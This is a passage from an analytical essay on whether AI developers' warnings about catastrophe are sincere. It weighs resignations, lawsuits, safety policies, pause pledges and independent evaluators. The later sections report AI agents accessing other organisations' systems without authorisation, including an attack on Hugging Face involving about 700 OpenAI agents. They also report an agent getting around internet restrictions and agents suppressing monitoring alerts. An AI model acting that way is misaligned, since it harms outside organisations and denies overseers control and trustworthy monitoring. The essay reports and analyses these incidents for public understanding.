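Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation from Anthropic prompted Hubinger's estimate, had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In Axios's *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he claims that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, added that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. Axios's reporters had talked to dozens of people inside the companies over several months and found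 them increasingly frightened.

Coxon gave up his first Anthropic shares by leaving after four months, two months before he would have received them, he told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026). He still had a financial interest through his shares in OpenAI, but he no longer had a reason to promote Anthropic. He probably wasn't seeking revenge either, since he said he hadn't seen the company compromise on safety to stay ahead of competitors. He feared that the pressure to race would make it cut corners later, and that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China was helping people justify going faster.

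Coxon's account of private fear is hard to check. Fortune (2026) criticised him for offering no specific evidence, such as examples of managers ignoring warning signs. He didn't name the executives or say what they had told him. Hubinger said that Coxon was right and that people at Anthropic do think AI could kill everyone, but this doesn't show that the company's executives sound calmer in public than in private. Amodei, at least, had publicly given a higher figure than Hubinger's 10%.

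Coxon's post was viewed more than 115 million times, far more attention than most earlier departures received. Fortune (2026) links this to public opinion turning against data centres in early 2026. The attention is therefore evidence of the audience's views more than of what Coxon knew.

#### Other people who left

Hinton left Google in 2023 to talk freely about the dangers of AI. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment work with Sutskever, left in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI the same year and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. He expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth, although OpenAI later said it wouldn't take them away. His refusal is better evidence of sincerity than an essay, because he expected to lose money by it and had little reason to advertise a company he was leaving.

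Other resignations are less informative. Futurism's *Doom and Gloom* reports that when Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, he wrote in a letter that the world was in peril from "a whole series of interconnected crises". It isn't clear how much of his worry was about AI. People who leave because they find the fears exaggerated also have less reason to announce it. A list of public resignations will therefore make developers' staff look more worried than they are.

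#### Emails from Musk v. OpenAI

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made public private messages from long before the company had a product to sell. They include the May 2015 email in which Altman proposed competing with Google. That February, he had written on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In September 2017, Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that OpenAI's goal was to avoid "an AGI dictatorship", and that the structure he wanted could give him absolute control over AGI. These messages support the view that the founders' fears were real, though some of those fears were about one another.

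The documents also show more ordinary motives. In January 2016 Sutskever wrote to Musk that OpenAI could share less of its science as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup". In private notes from 2017, Brockman asked himself what would take him to a billion dollars.

Even private messages are written for an audience. Altman was writing to a rich potential backer already known for fearing AI, so he had a reason to stress the danger. Each side in the lawsuit also chose the messages that helped its case. The jury rejected Musk's claims in May 2026 because he had brought them too late, so the verdict didn't settle whether the founders had misled him.

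### Advertising, regulation, recruitment and blame

Axios reports that critics accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of exaggerating their products' power to raise their valuations. If the critics are right, the warnings should make the products look impressive and should intensify when the companies need money. Some evidence fits these predictions. A system that could take over the world would presumably also be good at writing software, and the warnings of September 2026 came while both companies were preparing to sell shares. The Associated Press described AI's combination of enormous risk and enormous potential as in some ways Anthropic's main selling point.

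But announcing that you have no plan for controlling your future product is poor advertising. The State of AI, a small news site, argued that no bank preparing a $2 trillion share sale would want that headline a few weeks before meeting investors, and that companies usually spend money to suppress such messages. OpenAI has also withheld a model, and the Los Angeles Times reported that Altman was delaying the company's listing because of safety risks. If OpenAI were using fear to sell shares, it would probably go ahead with the listing. It may also have had commercial reasons to wait, since Anthropic had overtaken it and it was far from making a profit.

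Critics also suspect developers of wanting regulation that would burden their rivals. If they are right, developers would be expected to support rules that established companies can easily afford and new ones can't. Amodei's proposals partly fit, because a company that has just raised about $80 billion can pay for testing and auditing, and a speed limit on everyone would help the current leaders stay in front. The leaders' interests also overlap, since Google's parent company owns nearly 10% of Anthropic, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026). But the same speed limit would slow the self-improvement on which Anthropic's business plan relies, and the company's political advocacy has so far led to conflict with the government rather than protection from competitors.

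The recruitment explanation predicts that warnings will attract researchers who fear AI, and that some of them will leave in protest when the company disappoints them. The State of AI explained Coxon's resignation this way. Coxon himself wrote that Anthropic's staff understood the stakes well, while OpenAI's "have not deeply internalized" them, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Recruitment gives leaders a reason to talk about danger whatever they believe, but it works only if many good researchers are sincerely afraid. It also makes agreement among the staff weaker evidence of danger, because if a company hires worried people, a survey that finds its staff worried mainly reflects its hiring.

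If a company wants to avoid later blame, we would expect it to issue careful warnings that cover everything and commit it to very little. This motive explains the prospectus better than the other explanations do, but it explains Hubinger's post poorly. Warning investors protects a company from claims by those investors, but the victims of an accident could use the same warnings to show that the company knew about the danger and went ahead anyway. A lawyer who wanted to limit Anthropic's liability would hardly have advised its head of alignment science to say that the company had no plan.

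Several of these motives can be at work at once. An executive may sincerely fear AI, notice that saying so attracts good researchers, and let a lawyer choose the words for investors. Private messages and resignations that required personal sacrifice make it hard to believe that the warnings are only marketing, but they don't show how much marketing influences which warnings the companies repeat.

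### Reasons to understate the danger

Anthropic told investors that its public positions have attracted criticism from "influential political figures". It fears consequences that include investigations, selective enforcement and worse treatment in government contracts (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). The company also mentioned "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel" (Rahman, 2026, *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump*). Such actions could do real damage, because the government had approved 219 people for H-1B skilled-worker visas at Anthropic since 2021.

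Anthropic had reason to worry. In February 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its models after the company refused to allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain. Nolan reports that a federal court largely sided with Anthropic in August, ruling that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against it. In September, a divided appeals panel upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The dispute shows that a company can suffer for defying the government, but because it was about military uses, it doesn't show that the government punishes warnings about extinction.

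Government concern about a model can also reduce its developer's sales. In June, the Commerce Department restricted exports of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and the company disabled them for all customers to ensure compliance, as Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports. The government later lifted the restrictions. A developer that expects similar restrictions has a reason to describe its next model as ordinary.

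Political pressure seems to have affected Anthropic's wording more than its positions. The company avoided naming Trump, who had mocked Amodei as a "perfect little angel" in September, but it told investors that it expected to continue its political advocacy.

Financial incentives push in the same direction. Amodei owns 1.3% of Anthropic, and Forbes estimated his wealth at $19.8 billion at the offer price. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which would still leave him about $4 billion. The most convenient belief for someone in his position is that AI is dangerous enough to need a careful company but not so dangerous that the company should stop building it. Amodei believes something close to this. It may be true, but he has less incentive than most people to look for evidence against it.

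When Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei said that the company's improved finances strengthened "our resolve to do the right thing". More money makes it easier to pay for safety research. But Anthropic's commitments for chips and data centres could reach about $1 trillion by 2045, according to Rahman. NDTV Profit notes that many of these costs are fixed, while revenue depends on how much customers use the models. A long pause would therefore be much more expensive for Anthropic now than when it was small.

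### How promises attract money

Sociologists have studied how claims about the future influence technology. In the sociology of expectations, a field that Borup, Brown, Konrad and van Lente reviewed in 2006, a promise is a way to gather the resources needed to fulfil it. The process runs in a loop:

1. Someone promises that a technology will achieve something valuable.
2. Investors, governments and researchers commit money and time to it.
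3. Their work produces partial results.
4. The results support a bigger promise, which attracts more money.

Moore's law is the best-known example of a prediction that helped to cause the progress it described. In 1965, Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling at regular intervals. Chip companies later used the trend to plan their research, partly because each expected its competitors to keep up with it.

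AI forecasts can work in the same way. Investors who believe that AI will transform the economy fund the chips that make it more capable. But funding does much more to make AI capable than to make it beneficial. Developers can buy data centres with investors' money, but curing a disease also takes trials, and sharing wealth fairly takes political decisions. Forecasts of capability may therefore help to bring about that capability without bringing about the benefits forecast alongside it.

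If a government acts on a warning about AI and so prevents a disaster, the person who gave the warning may look foolish because nothing terrible happened. Warnings also attract resources. A funder who fears AI may pay for safety research, and an investor who hears only that the technology is powerful may invest in it.

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie found a related pattern in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), his study of nuclear missile guidance. The engineers who built guidance systems knew how many assumptions the accuracy figures depended on and were often unsure of the figures. Managers and military users, who were committed to the missiles but didn't do the technical work, were more confident. Outsiders and supporters of rival weapons, such as bombers, were the most doubtful. MacKenzie called the dip in uncertainty among committed users the "certainty trough".

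If the same pattern holds for AI, investors and customers should be more confident than the researchers who train the models. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan to align superintelligence fits this. Marks's remark that senior employees worry more doesn't seem to fit, since senior people usually do less of the technical work. But worry is different from certainty, and someone may worry more because they are less sure that the next model will be controllable. Missile engineers could also test their rockets, which nobody can do with a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet. MacKenzie's pattern is therefore a good reason not to treat a salesperson's confidence as expertise, but it can't be used to judge whether the researchers' fears are accurate.

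### Why a motive does not refute a claim

A financial motive gives someone a reason to make a claim whether or not it is true. Suppose a person puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% and then hears a warning from a developer. If the developer would have given the same warning even if AI were safe, the ratio in the formula above is 1, and the estimate should stay at 10%. It would be a mistake to lower it to 1% because the warning was good for business. The motive removes the warning's value as evidence, but it isn't evidence that AI is safe.

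Reassurance should also be judged by the evidence, not by the speaker's motive. Tobacco companies had an obvious motive to deny that smoking causes cancer, but research on smokers is what proved them wrong. A company that wants to avoid regulation has a similar motive to dismiss warnings about AI as hype, and it could still be right.

The computer scientist Cal Newport offers a better kind of objection to Hubinger's estimate, one that doesn't depend on whether Hubinger gains from his warning. He points out that millions of programmers use AI agents every day without anyone fearing that they will go rogue, and that OpenAI scanned tens of millions of records of its coding agents and found no high-severity incidents. The agents that carried out the attacks of summer 2026 had hacking tools and models with their guardrails removed. Hubinger's reply, that his estimate concerns future superintelligence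 rather than today's coding agents, doesn't depend on motives either.

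## What commitments and incidents show about stated views

Developers' sacrifices are better evidence of their beliefs than their statements. Anthropic could warn investors about existential risk in its prospectus at almost no cost, but stopping a training run because of that risk costs money, and a company that doesn't believe in the danger has little reason to do it.

Suppose we again start with a 50% chance that a company's leaders seriously fear catastrophe. If leaders who fear it would halt an important training run 40% of the time, and leaders who don't would halt one 5% of the time, seeing a halt raises that chance to 89%. The prospectus warning raised it only to 54%.

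A promise to stop in the future costs nothing on the day a company makes it. Three things make it credible:

- **A clear trigger.** Everyone can tell when the promise applies.
- **An outside judge.** Someone other than the company decides whether it has kept its word.
- **A penalty.** Breaking the promise costs the company more than keeping it.

A company that cares only about money will keep a promise if

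Cost of keeping it < chance of getting caught × penalty

If keeping a promise to delay a model would cost a company $1 billion, and a judge has a 50% chance of noticing a breach, the penalty has to exceed $2 billion to deter one. A company that accepts such a penalty risks money, so we learn something about its beliefs when it agrees. If there is no penalty, we learn very little until keeping the promise becomes expensive.

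### Promises built into the companies

OpenAI's Charter promise to stop competing with a safer rival could require the company to give up its whole business. Under the Charter, a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the rival will build AGI within two years. But OpenAI decides which rivals count as "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious", and nobody can punish it for deciding wrongly. OpenAI kept competing with Anthropic even after Amodei forecast powerful AI within a year or two. OpenAI may think Anthropic is further from AGI than Amodei believes, or not careful enough, and either judgment would be consistent with the clause. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, asked the company to confirm that it still stands by the promise.

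OpenAI began as a nonprofit. When it started taking investors' money in 2019, it capped their returns, limiting the earliest investors to 100 times their investment. The cap would reduce investors' returns only if the company became extraordinarily successful, so it was much easier to offer in 2019 than to keep by 2025. OpenAI removed the cap in its October 2025 restructuring, which turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a legally stated public purpose. The nonprofit kept the power to appoint and remove the corporation's directors.

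The attorneys general of California and Delaware demanded concessions before they allowed OpenAI's recapitalization. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) said the concessions would ensure that "safety will be prioritized". Not For Private Gain counts 20 concessions. It considers the most important to be the requirement that directors consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' profits, when they make decisions about safety and security. A committee of the nonprofit's board can also stop a release. These promises are much more credible than the Charter's, because OpenAI made them to officials who can take it to court.

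The committee has used its power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Musk's lawsuit that it had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model, and that its requests for information had held up others. But he is the only member of the nonprofit's board who doesn't also sit on the company's board. OpenAI had a year to name a second director who would serve only the nonprofit, but hadn't done so ten months after the restructuring. Not For Private Gain also found no public evidence that the nonprofit has staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The nonprofit's stake in OpenAI is worth close to $200 billion, and stopping a release could reduce that value.

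Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Delaware law requires its directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against the public benefit and the interests of people the company affects, but doesn't set how much weight each gets. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce this balance. The law therefore allows Anthropic's directors to put safety ahead of profit but doesn't require them to.

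Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a stronger check. Its trustees own no shares in Anthropic, which said in 2023 that they would eventually choose a majority of its directors. A large enough majority of shareholders could change this without the trustees' consent, and the board only has to consult the trust before changing Anthropic's safety policy. But under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the trust must approve any decision to go ahead with a risky model if the decision depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose. That reasoning is a version of the argument that someone else would build it anyway, so it makes sense to involve people who don't profit from accepting the argument.

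### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 as a set of if-then promises. For example, if a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, the company would introduce stricter safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. A revision in 2024 kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

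Anthropic judged its own compliance with the policy, and a breach would have had few consequences for the company beyond damage to its reputation. It could also revise the policy, and had warned in earlier versions that it might weaken important commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

In version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped the general promise to pause. It replaced it with three things:

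- **Two lists of precautions.** One contains what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do. The other contains what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it says it can't commit to alone.
- **A Frontier Safety Roadmap.** This is a set of public goals. Anthropic will grade its own progress towards them, but they "are not hard commitments".
- **Risk Reports every three to six months.** Anthropic must explain in them whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. Outside experts have to review a report if it covers highly capable models and leaves out important information.

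Anthropic's Risk Reports come close to a regular public judgement of net benefit, although they don't have to give probabilities or values. The chief executive and a designated safety officer normally make the final decision.

Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. For now, it defines "highly capable" as a model that could fit two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year.

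| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a significant lead, and clearly no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Delay until its own precautions are at least as good |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that costs no more | Try to match it, but not necessarily delay |

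There is no promise to delay when a careless competitor is close behind. A competitor is likely to be that close, because the leading developers release their models at nearly the same time.

#### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' answer

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. The first was that its test results were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models come out before such studies finish.

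Anthropic's other reasons were that governments had acted slowly and that one company might be unable to put some future safeguards in place alone. The research organisation RAND had concluded that protecting models from the most capable attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic also argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace.

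Anthropic could have kept the old promise by defining the future safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily. It said this would have undermined the policy's purpose, and that it preferred to admit the problem before its models reached those levels. It also credited the old policy with some successes, including pushing it to build better filters against dangerous requests. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months.

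Critics answer that a pledge to pause matters only when pausing would set a company back, and that Anthropic abandoned this one as that moment approached. Anthropic also had competitors in 2023, so the danger of falling behind them was not new. I think both sides are partly right, because admitting that a promise is unworkable is more honest than keeping it in name only, but the next such promise deserves less trust.

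Anthropic didn't say it revised the policy because AI had turned out to be safer than expected, so the revision is poor evidence that its leaders had stopped fearing catastrophe. It is better evidence that they wouldn't accept falling behind to prevent one, at least if they thought pausing alone would achieve little. By 8 July, the company had revised the policy four more times, according to the change log in a later edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

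### OpenAI's framework and the effect of fines

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework commits it to stop developing a model once it reaches the "Critical" level in certain dangerous fields. OpenAI planned to update the framework before this happened, because it didn't yet specify the safeguards such a model would need, but Astra reached the Critical level for cyber capabilities first. OpenAI slowed some of its training and announced new protections, which Not For Private Gain criticized as improvised. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August without having updated the framework. Reaching the Critical level did lead to a pause, but OpenAI alone decided when it had done enough to resume.

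California now requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it. Fines make the commitments in a framework more credible, but also give companies a reason to commit to less. In May 2026, OpenAI published a document separate from its Preparedness Framework to comply with this law and European rules. Not For Private Gain found the new document weaker because it omits the commitment to stop at the Critical level and says only that OpenAI "may" seek outside input. Anthropic also uses separate documents to comply with such laws.

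### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". Each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of fixing problems. The controls should also stop models from breaking into other systems. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't name a common auditor or a single testing method.

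The companies gave up little by signing, and refusing might have angered the president, so their signatures are almost no evidence of what they believe. The accord may still have been useful, since both Anthropic and OpenAI mentioned it when they announced that outside evaluators would work inside their companies.

| Promise | Clear trigger | Outside judge | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter clause | Partly | None | None |
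| OpenAI's restructuring agreements | Partly | State attorneys general | Legal action |
| Anthropic's benefit-corporation status | No | Courts, if shareholders sue | Court order |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Partly | Trustees without shares | New directors |
| Anthropic's pause pledge, until February 2026 | Partly | None | None |
| Anthropic's policy since then | In two situations | Reviewers, in some cases | None |
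| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Yes | None | None |
| White House accord | No | An auditor the company chooses | None |

### The incidents of 2026

Agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation in 2026. The most serious case was the July attack on Hugging Face, in which about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents took part. OpenAI later called the attack a "warning shot".

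The actions of OpenAI's staff before the attack are better evidence of the company's priorities than the attack itself. On 27 June, they linked suspicious activity to the evaluation, but advised that stopping it "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI fixed it and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. The monitors that read the models' reasoning were not running on these evaluations. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had disclosed the attack.

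California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, blaming a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). If he is right, the leaders' warnings had too little influence on daily work. The warnings could still be sincere, because people can believe in a risk and fail to act on it. Surgeons, for example, know about infection but still need reminders to wash their hands.

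Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that Bonta wants $2,500 per violation. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says he described the attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The penalty would be $200,000 if each incident counted as one violation, or about $42.5 million if each of the more than 17,000 actions in the July attack did. Neither amount would matter much to a company of OpenAI's size. But Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta also wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, which could cost it far more. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major developer has identified.

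### The pauses and their cost

In August, OpenAI put a two-week pause on the training that prepares its latest models for release, and its largest planned run did not start until 28 August. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 89 days, as METR estimates, a two-week delay to OpenAI's whole programme would have made the tasks its best model could complete on any given date about 10% shorter. Only part of the work stopped, so the actual effect was probably smaller.

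OpenAI announced a broader pause in late September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. The company said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was allowed to do.

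Withholding a finished model from paying customers is much stronger evidence of concern than publishing an essay. But OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waited only weeks for a successor. That release doesn't show when the training pause ended, because OpenAI could have done much of the work before the pause began.

Anthropic put off training its next model until at least January 2027. It no longer had a general promise to pause, so the delay is better evidence of its leaders' beliefs than the old pledge was, although money from its share sale made waiting easier. Meta also delayed its Muse model.

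These delays were short enough to fit between product releases, while a year-long pause would be a much harder test. Investors seem to think a real slowdown would be expensive. When the midterm results made a slowdown look more likely, Nvidia's shares fell 9.3% in a day and AMD's fell 17.3%, according to NDTV.

### Whether the evaluators got in

On 12 September, Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI, matching Anthropic's pledge. Six days later, more than 100 researchers and others set out what would make such access credible in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted each company to have several evaluators who have full control over what they write, have no other significant business with the developer, and are open about their access and methods.

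Anthropic took 33 days to start giving a METR team employee-like access. It announced the start on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that the team has six people, and that Anthropic's staff can tell them almost anything except users' data, legal matters and details of model architecture. Anthropic can ask METR to remove such information from its reports but can't forbid publication. Anthropic is also working with the consultancy Accenture, which would probably fail the forum's test of independence because it announced a large commercial partnership with Anthropic in December 2025.

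Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He pointed out that large banks have teams of resident examiners, and he expected the evaluators to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. His objection is a good reason to add people, but six evaluators who choose where to look can still find problems that a company would rather not mention.

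OpenAI took 65 days. On 16 November, the day California sued it, the company named four evaluators in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- Apollo Research will send six people for four months to look for signs that models covertly work against their developers.
- METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misbehaviour that the company's own tests may have missed, and will also test its monitors.
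- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

This access is narrower than an employee's. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to staff and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them.

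Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can say when OpenAI has refused. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits essential. These explanations let readers see where evidence is missing.

Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired, called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI said no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that the programme didn't meet the pledge.

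By December 2026, Anthropic had begun to do what it promised, while OpenAI had begun something more limited. Apollo's four months would run into 2027, so it was too early to know how OpenAI would respond to an embarrassing result.

### What the leaders said before and after

Amodei and Altman both asked for stricter limits after the July attack than before it, and Altman's position changed more, but both still thought AI was worth building. Amodei was reacting to the speed of progress as well as to the attack.

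OpenAI kept some of its earlier reasoning. Altman and Pachocki have argued that the future will be safer if many people have access to powerful AI, and have compared its safeguards to seat belts and better roads. The comparison fits customers' misuse of a product better than it fits the July attack, in which the agents caused trouble before OpenAI had released the most capable model involved.

### How much an incident should change an estimate

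Suppose someone gives a 10% chance that advanced AI poses a catastrophic danger, and then learns of an incident that is three times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. A 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by three gives 3 to 9, or a 25% chance.

People can agree on this method and still react very differently to the same news. Someone who started at 1% would rise only to about 3%. Someone who started at 10% but thought the incident only 1.2 times as likely if the danger is real would rise to about 12%. Newport's objection is of this second kind, because it holds that agents with hacking tools and no guardrails might attack other systems whether or not superintelligence is dangerous.

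Someone who already expected the incident should also change their estimate very little. If they were 95% sure that something like it would happen soon, the incident can raise a 10% estimate to 10.5% at most. Barely changing an estimate may therefore be as consistent for a pessimist as for a sceptic.

If poorly isolated test environments explain the OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta incidents, the second and third add much less evidence than the first. Treating all three as independent would then count some of the same evidence more than once, multiplying the odds by 27 and raising the probability from 10% to 75%.

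People also disagree about what the incidents show. Bonta rejected "science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI and blamed OpenAI's management. Even if he is right, the incidents matter to anyone who thinks AI will be a net benefit provided that developers take adequate precautions. In the earlier example, AGI brings a gain of 4 with adequate precautions and a loss of 36 without them. If the chance of adequate precautions falls from 95% to 85%, the expected net benefit falls from +2 to −2, even if our beliefs about superintelligence stay the same.

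#### Evidence in the other direction

If an incident would raise someone's estimate that a danger is real, a year without one should lower it. Anyone who only ever revises upward is not weighing evidence. Suppose an incident within a year has a 60% chance if the danger is real and a 20% chance if it isn't. An incident would then raise a 10% estimate to 25%, and a year without one would lower it to about 5%.

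Successful containment should also count as evidence, though perhaps not equally. People regained control after the July attack, which is reassuring about systems of that strength. A pessimist could reasonably argue that stronger systems may still tend to break rules but will lack the weakness that made these agents easy to stop. That argument assumes safeguards won't improve as quickly as the models do. A lack of known incidents is also less reassuring if agents can hide what they do, and OpenAI reported in October that some agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts.

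Scientific results mainly affect the benefit side of the calculation. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, if it stands, is a reason to expect larger benefits from AI research, but it doesn't make a catastrophe less likely. It may make one more likely within ten years, because it suggests that very capable systems are closer. In the three-outcome example used to introduce expected value, raising the value of the good outcome from 10 to 12 improves the total from −4 to −2.8. If the same result also raises the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 12% and lowers the chance of the neutral outcome by the same amount, the total falls to −4.8.
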